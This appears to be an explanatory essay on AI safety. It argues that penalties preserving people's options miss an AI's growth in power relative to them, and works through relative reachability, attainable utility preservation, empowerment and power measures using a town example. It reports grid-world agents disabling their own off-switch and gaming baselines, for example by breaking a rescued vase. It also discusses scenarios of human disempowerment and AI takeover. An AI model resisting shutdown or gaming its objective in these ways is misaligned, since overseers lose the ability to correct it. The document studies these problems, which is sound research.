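# Absolute versus relative power in protecting people's options from AI

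## What does it mean to keep every option and still lose power?

An option penalty is a term in an AI's objective that lowers its score when its actions reduce what someone is able to achieve. AI safety researchers have proposed such penalties so that an AI can do a task without damaging other things people might care about. But if the penalty counts only what people lose, it doesn't lower the AI's score when the AI becomes vastly more powerful and people keep all their options.

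Suppose a town shares a region with an AI. The town can settle four yes-or-no matters on its own: whether to keep its school, dam its stream, hold a weekly market and allow houses on the common. These choices make 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, and the town can secure any one of them. The AI also starts with four yes-or-no matters of its own, so it too can reach 16 outcomes. Then it improves until it controls sixteen such matters, which make 65,536 combinations. The town can still secure each of its 16 outcomes.

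An option penalty that tracks the town's 16 outcomes stays at zero throughout, so it registers no loss of power. But the other party, which was once the town's equal, now has 4,096 times the town's reach.

### Why protect options at all

An option is an outcome that a person can bring about if they choose to, and a person's option set is all of their options. Protecting the set is attractive because an AI can do it while knowing very little about people. To keep the townspeople's 16 outcomes within reach, it only needs to know what those outcomes are and what would block them. Making the townspeople happy would require a correct account of what they want, even though they disagree with one another and change their minds.

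Alex Turner, who proposed a penalty called attainable utility preservation, gave roughly this motive in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk. Turner's idea was that an agent could preserve its ability to do a range of different things, remain unaware of the true human goal, and still come out well. (The abilities in question are the agent's own, not people's, a difference that matters a good deal once anyone tries to measure options.)

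Other researchers have instead rewarded an AI for enlarging someone's options. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, put a helper and a "leader" into small grid worlds. In one, a door between the leader and an apple stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch that the leader couldn't work. The helper was rewarded for widening the range of positions the leader could reach, not for the apple. Across three environments, such helpers did about as well as agents trained explicitly to cooperate, and sometimes better. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, got a similar result. In all five training runs, their robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and then step out of the way, without guessing where the human wanted to go.

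So a helper can assist people without knowing their goals, at least in a grid world. But in both experiments the helper had no task of its own, and neither experiment tested what happens when the helper becomes more powerful than the person it helps.

### Absolute and relative power

Absolute power is how much a person or an AI can bring about, measured without comparison to anyone else. Relative power is how much one party can bring about compared with another. It can be expressed as a share, a ratio or the ability to prevail when the two want different things.

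The town's absolute power stays at 16 outcomes, but its relative power, meaning its share of the combined total, falls from a half to one part in 4,097. The size of the fall depends on the scale. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a measure in which a person who is certain to achieve whichever of k goals they choose has log₂ k bits of power. This amounts to counting yes-or-no choices instead of combinations. On that scale the town still has 4 bits and the AI has 16, so the town's share falls from a half to a fifth.

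Neither share determines who would win a dispute. If the AI cannot affect the school, the town wins every dispute about it, however unequal the totals are.

Heitzig and Potham discuss a similar case. Their proposed AI tries to increase human power, and they expect it might acquire even more power for itself along the way. Their example is a robot that does research and tells a person everything it finds, when only the robot can understand some of the findings. The person gains power, but the robot gains more. In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham call it "debatable" whether this is a problem as long as people do not lose power, and they do not discuss it further. The town is slightly worse off than the person in their example because it gains nothing, but it raises the same question.

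### Power to and power over

Political theorists have argued for decades about whether power is the ability to do things or control over other people, and the two definitions lead to different conclusions about the town example.

The best-known definition of power over others comes from Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957), which says that A has power over B to the extent that A "can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do". Someone who stands on a street corner and commands drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who directs the same drivers off their usual route does have power over them. Dahl measured this power as the probability that B acts in a certain way if A does something to bring it about, minus the probability that B acts that way if A does nothing. In his example, a student has a 1 in 100 chance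 of reading a certain book over the holidays, which rises to 99 in 100 if the professor threatens to fail him for not reading it. The professor's power over the student's holiday reading is therefore 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.

The same calculation works for the town. Say there is a 1 in 10 chance that the town dams its stream if the AI is silent, and a 9 in 10 chance if the AI lets the town know it would like a dam. The AI's power over the town on this matter is the difference, 0.8. Both outcomes, dam and no dam, are still among the town's 16, so the town could refuse the AI's preference, but there is only a 1 in 10 chance that it would.

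Dahl also separated the amount of someone's power from its base, meaning the resources they could use to influence others. A base has no effect until someone uses it. The jump from 16 outcomes to 65,536 enlarges the AI's base, but it doesn't by itself show anything about the AI's power over the town, which depends on what the AI does with that base and how the town responds. Dahl also did not think that power over others can always be reduced to a single figure. He could almost always get ten students to attend a Friday examination, and the New Haven police could stop about half of the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. Dahl thought any answer to who had more power would be arbitrary.

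Power to do things is a different idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) traces it from Thomas Hobbes through Hannah Arendt to Hanna Pitkin and Peter Morriss, for whom power is a capacity that someone may have and never use. Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power* (2013) quotes Pitkin's observation that a man's power to accomplish something by himself "is not relational at all". Option sets describe this kind of power. The town's 16 outcomes are things it has the power to do, and one could list them without mentioning the AI.

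Theorists disagree about how power over people relates to power to do things. Pitkin held that they are separate concepts. Others, including Steven Lukes and Amy Allen, treat power over people as one kind of power to do things, namely the capacity to impose one's will. If they are right, the AI's 65,536 outcomes may include some in which the town does something it otherwise would not do, but the total does not show how many.

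### Three ways to be disempowered

The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses this distinction to reject the argument that people will lose power because AI will gain it and one party's gain is always another's loss. That premise holds for illegitimate power over others, since nobody can dominate without someone to dominate, but it doesn't hold for the power to do things. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and able to do a great deal, while the patients, now healthy, can do more as well. The power that people expect AI systems to seek is mostly the power to get things done. So the AI's growth does not by itself take anything from the town, and anyone who thinks the town has lost something needs a further argument.

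Bales distinguishes three forms the loss could take, and keeping people's options does not protect equally well against all of them.

An option penalty protects best against what Bales calls incapacitation, the loss of the capacity to build a good day-to-day life by getting food and shelter, forming friendships, and doing things that matter. Bales thinks this is most likely if an AI has open-ended goals and keeps taking resources to pursue them, including land and materials that people need. If an AI did this to the town, it would remove outcomes from the town's list, and the penalty would register each one. But the penalty protects only what is on the list, so the town could keep 16 outcomes secure and still have no food if the list left food out.

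Bales uses "domination" to mean illegitimate power over someone, but power over people can also be legitimate. Bales borrows Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good. The AI that gets its dam has power over the town, and whether it dominates the town depends on how it got that power and whose interests it serves. The penalty is zero either way, because the town could still say no. If the AI used force to stop the town from leaving the stream alone, the penalty would no longer be zero. But the penalty doesn't capture steering, and Bales points out that an AI could direct a great deal of human labour simply by getting rich and hiring people.

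Bales gives a reason to doubt that the danger of domination grows with the gap in power. An AI has a motive to control people while their work is useful to it or their resistance could hurt it, but a sufficiently advanced AI may gain little from using their work or suppressing their resistance. An AI with 4,096 times the town's reach might therefore leave the town alone when one with four times the town's reach would not. But Bales also notes that an AI with no use for people has one less reason to avoid harming them.

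Disenfranchisement, the last of the three, is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales gives an example much like the town, but on a far larger scale. People keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society on it, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there in which humans have no say. Bales leaves partly open whether this is disempowerment. Some would say it isn't, since people can still do everything a flourishing society needs, and Bales suspects that whether people use the word depends on whether they think the arrangement is bad.

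*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways civilisation could fail, is less hesitant and lists permanent disempowerment as an endpoint separate from extinction and collapse. It allows that disempowered people could be numerous and materially prosperous, but adds the condition that they have no realistic way to regain their influence. This excludes ordinary delegation, in which people keep the ability to change the rules. By this test, the town is disempowered only if it and its neighbours can no longer change the terms on which the AI operates, so the ratio of 4,096 to 1 does not settle the matter. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* quotes Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, who argue that people could lose their influence step by step as machines become the more competitive choice in nearly every role, even without coordinated power-seeking by AI.

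Option penalties can count influence as an option, but this only helps where someone had the power to decide the outcome. If the town could once decide the region's future and now cannot, it has lost an option like any other. In most cases, though, nobody had that power. A single voter cannot secure the result of an election, so "my side wins" was never one of that voter's options, and the voter cannot lose it. Millions of people could therefore lose their joint say while each of them kept exactly the same options. One could measure what groups can achieve together, and Heitzig and Potham mention such a measure in a footnote, but they base their own on individuals.

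### The same actions or the same goals

"The town keeps every option" can mean that the same actions remain available or that the same goals remain attainable. If the AI starts delivering the same goods as the weekly market to every door in the region for less, the town can still put up its stalls on Saturday, but people may no longer be able to make a living from them.

The two often coincide in simple settings, which may be why they are easy to confuse. Franzmeyer and colleagues used measures of both kinds. One counts the states the leader can reach within a given number of steps. Another measures only how varied the leader's next move is, as a proxy for that count, assuming that different moves lead to different states. The measures gave broadly similar results on the grids. Franzmeyer and colleagues concede that the assumption often fails in complex, real-world environments, which surely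 include a region where a much stronger party can change what an action leads to.

Heitzig and Potham measure a person's power by how likely they are to attain each possible goal, given how the AI and everyone else behaves. By this measure, extra actions can leave a person with less power, because when there are too many to choose from, people make so many mistakes that they get what they want less often.

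Much of the disagreement about option penalties depends on whether an "option" means an action people can take or a goal they can attain whatever the AI does. If only actions have to remain available, people could keep their votes, their shops and their right to sue even if none of these achieved anything, and hardly anyone would call that safe. If every goal has to stay attainable, much of what critics fear already counts as a lost option, so the case for worrying about relative power has to rest on their remaining fears. The town example uses this second, more demanding sense, but only for the 16 outcomes on the list, so it doesn't specify what happens to anything else the town might care about.

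There are four ways in which the town might still lose out:

- The AI may come to need the town's agreement less and so get better terms from it, although the town would fare no worse than before without a deal.
- Some goods, such as the best building land, go to whoever can offer most for them, and a town that stands still will lose them to a party that grows.
- The town may give up its own ways of doing things for better ones that the AI supplies, and then have its options only while the supply lasts, much as the leader could reach the apple only while the helper stood on the switch.
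- The AI may be able to interfere in the town's affairs whenever it likes and never do so, which on the view of domination that Philip Pettit and Robert Sparrow defend is bad enough already.

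## How do existing methods measure the options an AI must leave people?

An option penalty usually sits inside a larger score. At each step the AI earns a reward for its task and loses points for having moved the world away from a baseline, meaning the situation that serves as the comparison. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the score as

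r − β · d(s; s′)

Here r is the task reward, s is the current state of the world, s′ is the baseline state, d is the distance between the two, and β sets how much weight that distance gets. If β is about right, an AI that has to cross a room walks around the vase in its path, because the detour barely reduces its reward, while an AI that has to make an omelette still breaks the eggs.

To define d, a designer has to decide whose abilities to count, what to compare them with, and whether gains matter as well as losses. The earliest measures count the AI's own abilities, and later ones count people's. Counting people's abilities is clearly better if the aim is to protect people, but a measure that counts only those abilities stays the same however powerful the AI becomes.

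### Relative reachability

Older safety rules required an AI to stay able to return to its starting state. Krakovna and colleagues found that a penalty based on this rule reaches its maximum as soon as the AI does anything irreversible, so it penalizes breaking a hundred vases no more than breaking one. They instead measured how much harder the AI had made it to reach each possible state of the world, not just the starting state.

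They call the ease of getting from state s to state y its reachability, R(s; y). If the AI needs N steps by the quickest route, R is γᴺ, where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. If there is no route, R is 0. The penalty averages the losses over all |S| states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the AI could have reached some state in two steps from the baseline. If it now needs four steps, that state adds 0.81 − 0.66 = 0.15 to the sum. If the AI can no longer reach the state at all, the state adds the full 0.81. If the AI can now reach it in one step, the difference is 0.81 − 0.90, which is negative, so the "max" sets it to 0. Making a state easier to reach therefore leaves the sum unchanged and cannot make up for losses elsewhere.

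"Relative" here means that the measure compares what the AI can reach now with what the same AI could have reached in the baseline. It doesn't measure relative power, because it doesn't compare the AI with the town or anyone else.

A poorly chosen baseline gives the AI a reason to interfere. In a grid-world sushi restaurant, an AI using the starting state as its baseline took a dish off the conveyor belt before it reached a customer, because eating it can't be undone. Comparing with what would have happened had the AI never acted solves this but creates another problem. In a second grid world, the AI earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt, then put it back so that it broke, because it would have broken without the AI. Krakovna and colleagues got the best results by comparing with what would have happened had the AI skipped only its latest action, an idea they took from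 Turner's work.

Reachability here always means what the AI itself can reach. Suppose the AI takes over the decision about the town's school. It can keep the school open or close it, so it can still reach both states and the penalty is zero. But the town has lost one of its four decisions, and with it half of its 16 outcomes. Heitzig and Potham note this as a general limitation of the early penalties, which measure what an AI's actions foreclose from the AI's perspective, not what people are capable of.

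### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. The designer gives the AI a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its real task. For each auxiliary goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the AI could achieve on that goal if it took action a in state s and then did its best. The penalty adds up how much an action changes these figures, compared with doing nothing for one step:

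PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Turner and colleagues divide this by a scale, usually the sum of all the Qᵢ(s, nothing), multiply the result by a weight λ, and subtract it from the task reward.

The auxiliary goals can be random, because an AI that pushes a crate into a corner, where nobody can get it out, becomes worse at many goals at once, including ones that no designer thought of. In one grid world, five random goals were enough to make the AI take the longer path that left the crate recoverable. Turner and colleagues wanted the AI to still be able to do the right task if its designers discover that they gave it the wrong one, so this method, too, measures the AI's own abilities.

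The vertical bars in the formula mean that a gain adds as much to the penalty as a loss of the same size. Gains need to count, even though nobody minds an AI that becomes better at the right task, because designers must be able to switch the AI off in order to correct it. An AI that has been shut down can achieve nothing, so hiding from its designers raises every Qᵢ compared with waiting for shutdown, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

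Turner and colleagues tested this in a grid world where the AI could disable its own off-switch. A version that penalised only losses disabled it, as did relative reachability. The full method left the switch alone and also passed the other four tests. To leave the switch alone, it had to simulate several steps ahead, because the AI had two chances to disable it. At the first, with a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch is worth 250 on the goal "stay on". Doing nothing is worth 249, because the AI can still disable the switch at the next step. Comparing these two values gives a penalty of only 1, whereas comparing disabling the switch with being shut down gives 250. Krakovna and colleagues compared the AI with one that had never acted and got similar results. Versions that penalised only losses disabled the switch, and versions that penalised all changes did not. They add that penalising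 gains makes it harder for the AI to bring about changes people would welcome.

Because this penalty counts gains, it rises when the AI in the town example becomes able to secure more outcomes. Suppose that each auxiliary goal is an outcome, worth 1 if the AI can secure it and 0 if it can't, and that a single action takes the AI from 16 such outcomes to 65,536. Dividing the change of 65,520 by the scale of 16 gives 4,095. With Turner's default weight of 0.67, the penalty for the action is about 2,744 points, compared with the 1 point earned for finishing the task in the grid worlds.

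The penalty is much smaller if the AI grows gradually. Each new yes-or-no matter it controls doubles the number of outcomes it can reach, which gives a ratio of 1, and the scale then doubles too. Twelve doublings take the AI from 16 outcomes to 65,536 for a total penalty of about 8 points. Growth that would have happened even if the AI had done nothing, such as an upgrade by its developers, adds no penalty.

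*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on the method by replacing the Qᵢ with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusting λ while the system runs, which gives a guarantee on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run.

### Future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from a plain reason for caring about side effects, which is that people may want the AI to do something else afterwards. An AI that has smashed the vase can't put flowers in it tomorrow. They therefore pay the AI a bonus for being able to do a task that nobody has chosen yet:

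bonus = β · D · Σ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability that task i is next, and Vᵢ(s) is the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the AI would need to complete task i. D is 1 once the current task has ended and 1 − γ before that.

In this basic form, the AI's score rises as it becomes more capable, such as when its outcomes increase from 16 to 65,536. The bonus also gives it a reason to take food away from someone who is about to eat, because once the food is eaten, the AI cannot do any later task that involves it.

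To remove that incentive, Krakovna and colleagues added an imaginary second agent that follows a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, while the real AI works on its task. Both then attempt the future task, and the AI is rewarded only when both have finished. If N′ is the number of steps the imaginary agent needs, Vᵢ becomes the expected value of γ raised to the larger of N and N′. If the AI could finish in two steps but the imaginary agent needs four, the AI's reward is discounted by four steps, so being faster than the imaginary agent doesn't change the reward. When chance plays no part, this method creates exactly the same incentives as relative reachability.

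In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues also disagree with Turner's baseline, which is what would happen if the AI skipped only its latest action. They recommend comparing with an AI that did nothing from the very start. Suppose an AI opens the door to leave for the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the AI closes the door behind it. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the AI does nothing further, so Turner's comparison gives the AI no reason to close the door. The choice of baseline also matters for growth in the AI's power, because Turner's comparison includes whatever power the AI has already gained in the next step's baseline.

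### What other agents can expect

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, objected that these methods take into account only how an AI's actions affect its own future abilities. Their AI does its task first, and other agents then act in whatever world it has left behind. The AI doesn't know who they are or what they want. It has a set of value functions V, each giving the return that some agent could expect from a given state, with a probability P(V) for each. When the AI's last action leaves the world in state s′, its reward for that action is

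α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

where r₁ is its own task reward and α₁ and α₂ are "caring coefficients" for itself and for others. This version pays the AI for helping. Another version replaces V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, so that the AI loses points for leaving others worse off but gains none for leaving them better off.

Giving other agents even a small weight can be enough to change what an agent does. In one experiment, two agents each needed the only key to a workshop. When the first agent gave the second no weight (α₂ = 0), it left with the key and scored −24, while the second scored −123. Returning the key would have lowered the first agent's score by 1 point and raised the second's by 90, so with any weight above 1/90 it returned the key, and the scores became −25 and −33. However, a large weight on one agent can hurt someone else.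 In another grid world, the AI gave a garden's owner so much weight that it built a fence around the garden, and a third agent had to take the long way round.

The measure does include other agents, but it tracks how well they can expect to do rather than what they are able to do. Someone who was always going to keep the school open loses no expected return when the AI removes the option of closing it. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also don't say where a realistic set of value functions would come from.

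### Control over what happens next

Empowerment measures how strongly an agent's own actions determine what happens next, whether or not the agent wants any of it. In the standard definition, the empowerment of a state s is

E(s) = max I(A; S | s)

where A is a sequence of the agent's actions, S is the state in which the world ends up, and I is their mutual information, the number of bits that knowing the actions would reveal about the result. The maximum is over all the ways the agent might choose its actions. If the town's choices lead to 16 distinguishable results, its empowerment is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. If everything turned out the same whatever the town did, it would be zero.

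Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) used this to build an assistant in *AvE*. Its reward is R + c · E, where R covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, E is the human's empowerment and c is a weight. There is no baseline, so more control for the human is always better. They tested it in a grid world where a simulated human was surrounded by heavy blocks that the assistant could move. For comparison, another assistant tried to guess the human's destination. When the human was in the centre of the grid and every square was a candidate, the human reached the goal in 50% of trials with the guessing assistant, because it sometimes put a block on the square the human wanted. With the empowerment assistant, the human reached the goal in every trial, but took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.3 in the guessing assistant's successful trials. When the guessing assistant had only two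 candidates, including the right one, it also succeeded every time and was faster than the empowerment assistant.

Calculating empowerment exactly takes a great deal of computation. In a study where real users had to land a simulated spacecraft, Du and colleagues replaced it with the variance of the states a person might end up in. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) drops the maximum from the definition and uses "effective empowerment", the mutual information between the actions a human actually takes and the states that follow.

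Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, used effective empowerment to measure harm to bystanders. They trained an assistant to empower one user, added up a bystander's empowerment over time, and compared the total with what the bystander would have had with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. The bystander had less empowerment than with the reference assistant in 27% to 96% of the generated grid worlds, depending on the conditions. Their everyday example is a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps booking the scarce meeting rooms.

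Yang and colleagues also explain that the older penalties miss some losses of empowerment, because a state can stay reachable through somebody else's actions. If the AI decides about the school and the town's vote no longer affects the result, the town's empowerment falls even though both results are still possible. A more capable assistant sometimes did less harm, and the harm depended heavily on the assistant's objective.

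In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues considered penalising a loss of empowerment, which is counted in bits of control. They noticed that the amount of control stays the same if an AI replaces one reachable state with another, so the AI could destroy a vase and put something else in its place without any penalty. Relative reachability would register the loss because it considers each state separately.

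### Goals people can attain

Heitzig and Potham object that empowerment is not about goals. They base their measure of human power on a person's ability to attain each of a wide range of goals, and derive its formulas from conditions they think any such measure should meet.

A goal is the set of states of the world in which the person has what they wanted. The capability C for a goal is 1 if the person has already attained it and 0 if they never can. Otherwise, C is γ times its expected value at the next step, where γ is slightly below 1. This makes C a discounted probability of success. If the town would get its dam next year with probability 0.8 and otherwise never, and γ is 0.99, then C is 0.792.

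To calculate C, the AI uses a model of how the person would behave if they had that goal, together with its own way of acting. (In their 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham modelled people as expecting the worst action that the AI had not ruled out, and assumptions of this sort can change the count a good deal.)

Individual power adds the capabilities up across all goals:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta) must exceed 1 because Heitzig and Potham want reliable options to count for more than unreliable ones. With ζ = 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, each with its own two possible outcomes, has four goals with C = ½, which gives log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. They suggest 2 as the natural value because it makes the scale symmetrical. A person who can bring about any of k outcomes has log₂ k bits, and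 a person who cannot influence which of k equally likely outcomes occurs has −log₂ k.

If we treat the town as a single person and ignore the small discount for delay, each of the 16 goals has C = 1. The sum is 16, so the town has 4 bits. If the AI grows without interfering in the town's affairs, every C stays at 1, so the town still has 4 bits.

The figure depends on people choosing well. If the townspeople were moderately fallible (a rationality of 3 on the scale Heitzig and Potham use for people who make mistakes), they would get the outcome they wanted about 57% of the time when choosing among 16, and their power would be 2.4 bits.

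One of the conditions, which Heitzig and Potham call neutrality, is that only the numbers matter and not which goal each number belongs to. This brings back the problem with swapping. If the AI takes the school decision away from the town and gives it an equally free choice of colour for the delivery vans, the town has 4 bits before and after. Only the designer's list of goals protects against this, since the measure would show the loss if the list left out van colours.

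*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that a person's individual power sets a lower bound on their empowerment, since nobody can reliably attain many different goals without having a lot of control. But high empowerment doesn't guarantee high power. Suppose an AI could give the town either its four decisions or a panel of a hundred lamps to switch on and off. The lamps provide 100 bits of empowerment and the decisions 4, so an AI that maximises empowerment would hand over the lamps, even if no one in town cared about them. The paper doesn't claim that either measure is a safe objective by itself.

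### Adding people together

An AI usually affects many people, so Heitzig and Potham need a total. They define present aggregate power as

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum runs over people and ξ (xi), a number above zero, sets how strongly the measure favours those with little power. Take ξ = 1 and two people with 4 bits each. The sum is 1/16 + 1/16, so P is 3. If one of them becomes enormously powerful and the other stays at 4 bits, P rises towards 4 and never gets past it. If the other drops to 3 bits at the same time, P ends up below 3, where it began. Nothing the AI gives to one person can make up for halving the other's outcomes.

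Higher values of ξ protect the weak even more. With ξ = 3, taking away someone's last yes-or-no choice outweighs anything the AI could do for seven others who each have one such choice. Heitzig and Potham concede that this may seem extreme and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. At ξ = 1, trade-offs between people with many options are milder. If two people have the same large number of options, the AI can make up for taking one from the first by giving two to the second. If the second already has twice as many as the first, the AI has to give five.

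A further formula combines P across future times and possible futures into long-term power, L, which the AI tries to raise, though not to the exclusion of everything else. Heitzig and Potham also sketch a use closer to an option penalty. The AI could pursue some other task, but could take an action only if it expected L to be at least as high as if today's P continued forever. In the town example P stays the same, so the growing AI meets this condition exactly.

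These formulas address inequality only among people, and adding the AI to the sum as one more individual would make matters worse. With ξ = 1, a town and an AI with 4 bits each have a joint P of 3, and when the AI grows to 16 bits, P rises to almost 4. The AI's growth counts as an improvement because P rises whenever someone gains and nobody loses, and the most powerful get hardly any weight.

### Why the AI's growth costs nothing

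The same argument applies to every penalty that depends only on what people can do. If H is any measure of people's capabilities, such a penalty is a function of H now and H in the baseline, and it is zero when the two are equal. The AI's own power does not appear in the function, so if H stays at its baseline value, the penalty is zero whether the AI has doubled its reach or multiplied it by 4,096. Giving the penalty a larger weight doesn't help, because it is still zero.

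| Measure | Whose abilities count | Compared with | AI's score when it grows and the town keeps its 16 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | The AI's (losses only) | A baseline state | Unchanged |
| Attainable utility preservation | The AI's (gains and losses) | Doing nothing for one step | Falls |
| Future tasks, basic form | The AI's | Nothing | Rises |
| Future tasks with a baseline | The AI's, up to the baseline level | An agent following the baseline policy | Unchanged |
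| *Be Considerate* | Other agents' expected returns | The starting state, in one version | Unchanged |
| Assistance by empowerment | The person's control | Nothing | Unchanged |
| Bystander disempowerment | The bystander's control | A reference assistant | Unchanged |
| Heitzig and Potham's power measures | People's attainable goals | Nothing, or today's level | Unchanged |

Attainable utility preservation is the exception, for reasons that have little to do with the balance of power. It counts the AI's abilities because its inventors wanted designers to be able to redirect the AI, and it penalises gains because they wanted designers to be able to switch it off. Relative reachability would respond in the same way if it penalised gains, a variant that Krakovna and colleagues tested. But neither penalty includes the town's 16 outcomes, so both would treat an AI that outgrew a helpless town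 the same as one that outgrew an equally powerful town.

The argument holds only if people's capabilities stay the same, and whether they do depends on which goals the designer has listed. Suppose the list had a seventeenth goal, "the AI can do no more than the town can". The town meets this goal at the start, so it has log₂ 17, or about 4.09 bits. Once the AI can do more than the town, the town has 4 bits. The measure would then register the AI's growth, but only as a loss of less than a tenth of a bit, and only because the designer had added that goal.

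### An AI that gains more than it gives

The formulas show how Heitzig and Potham's research robot could gain more power than it gives, since only the robot can understand some of its findings. Suppose it makes ten discoveries, each of which gives anyone who understands it one new yes-or-no choice, and the person understands two. The robot gains 10 bits and the person gains 2, but only the person's 2 bits enter the objective. The robot would therefore prefer a line of research that yielded three discoveries the person could use in full, even though its own gain would fall to 3 bits. The objective rewards the AI's power only as a means, because a more capable robot can usually do more for people. Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to protect its own existence and functionality for the same reason.

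The paper lists growing inequality between individual humans and AI systems among the possible side effects of its approach, but adds that this would happen only where it increased aggregate human power. Yet according to the abstract, one aim is to manage the balance of power between humans and AI agents, and according to an appendix, P makes it possible to reason about that balance. That would require a measure of the AI's power to compare with P, and the paper defines power only for humans.

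## How does the count depend on what the AI is assumed to do?

What people can achieve depends on how others behave, so counting a town's options requires an assumption about what the AI does. The earlier count of 16 outcomes assumed that the AI left the town alone. An AI with a veto, perhaps because it runs the region's electricity and transport, could stop any change to the school, the stream, the market or the common, but couldn't force one. One of the 16 combinations is the present arrangement, and each of the other 15 involves at least one change that the AI could stop.

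| Assumed behaviour | What the AI does | Outcomes the town can bring about | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Settles its own sixteen matters however the town asks | 1,048,576 | 20 |
| Absent | Nothing | 16 | 4 |
| Predicted | Never uses its veto, as in the past | 16 | 4 |
| Self-interested | Vetoes the dam, because it cools its machines with the stream | 8 | 3 |
| Hostile | Vetoes every change the town tries to make | 1 | 0 |

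The abilities of the town and the AI stay the same from row to row. Changing only the assumption about what the AI will do with its abilities raises the town's count from one outcome to more than a million.

### Losing without losing an action

People can lose the ability to achieve something even when the AI has no veto and blocks nothing, as in the game of matching pennies. The person and the AI each put down a coin, heads or tails up, without seeing the other's. The person wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't, and the AI gets the reverse.

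If the AI always plays heads, the person can play heads too and win 1 every round. If the AI plays heads with probability 0.75 each round, the person's best plan is still heads, but it earns an average of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 a round. If the AI plays heads and tails with equal probability, the person can expect 0 whatever they do. If the AI could see the person's coin before putting down its own, the person would lose 1 every round.

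The person could play heads or tails throughout. The AI never removed either action. It only played better.

To use "what would have happened had the AI done nothing" as a baseline, the designer must first decide what takes the AI's place, because without the AI there is no second coin to match. If the replacement is a coin left heads up, the person can win 1, but if someone tosses the coin each round, the person can expect 0.

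Whether an option penalty would register the AI's improvement depends on what the penalty counts. When the AI goes from always playing heads to playing at random, the person still has two actions. If the outcome is defined as which side each coin shows, empowerment stays at 1 bit, since the person still controls one of the coins. If the outcome is only whether the coins match, empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.

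The individual power that Heitzig and Potham define falls further. Take two goals, "the coins match" and "the coins differ". Against an AI that always plays heads, the person can achieve whichever goal they choose, which gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Against random play, each goal succeeds half the time, so with their suggested exponent of 2 the person has log₂(¼ + ¼) = −1 bit. This measure falls only if the designer calculates the person's chances from how the AI plays now. If the model still assumes that the AI always plays heads, the figure stays at 1 bit and the penalty at zero.

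### How much power there is to go round

Turner's own measure of power, which researchers write as POWER to keep it apart from the everyday word, is the average best result an agent can get across many possible goals. In its simplest form it is

POWER = E[max r(a)]

where r is a reward function that stands for one possible goal, the maximum is over the agent's actions a, and E averages over the goals. If each outcome's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent with one outcome has a POWER of 0.5, and an agent with two has 0.67, because it can take the better one. The town's 16 outcomes give it 0.94. The AI's 65,536 give it very nearly 1. So on this scale the AI's enormous growth adds less than 0.06, since an agent that can already pick the best of 16 has little to gain from more choice.

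That formula has no place for anyone else's behaviour. Jacob Stavrianos, in a project that Turner mentored, supplied one by fixing how all the other players act and then asking how well a player could do:

POWER of player i = E[max fᵢ(t, a, others' strategies)]

Here t is player i's goal, and fᵢ is player i's expected reward for taking action a while the others follow their strategies. E again averages over goals.

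Stavrianos then proved that in a constant-sum game, where the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, c, the players' POWER adds up to at least c. The sum equals c exactly when the players are at a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies.

A player's POWER is the best they could get against the others' strategies, so it can't be less than what they actually get. What the players actually get adds up to c, so their POWER adds up to c or more. The two sums are equal only if no player could have done better, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. Away from equilibrium, the total exceeds c because it counts the same reward twice. A player who makes a mistake could have won more by avoiding it, and the opponent could have won more by exploiting it.

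In matching pennies c is 0, and each player has only one goal, so there is nothing to average over.

| The AI plays | The person plays | Person's POWER | AI's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | Always heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Always heads | At random | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| At random | Always heads | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| At random | At random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

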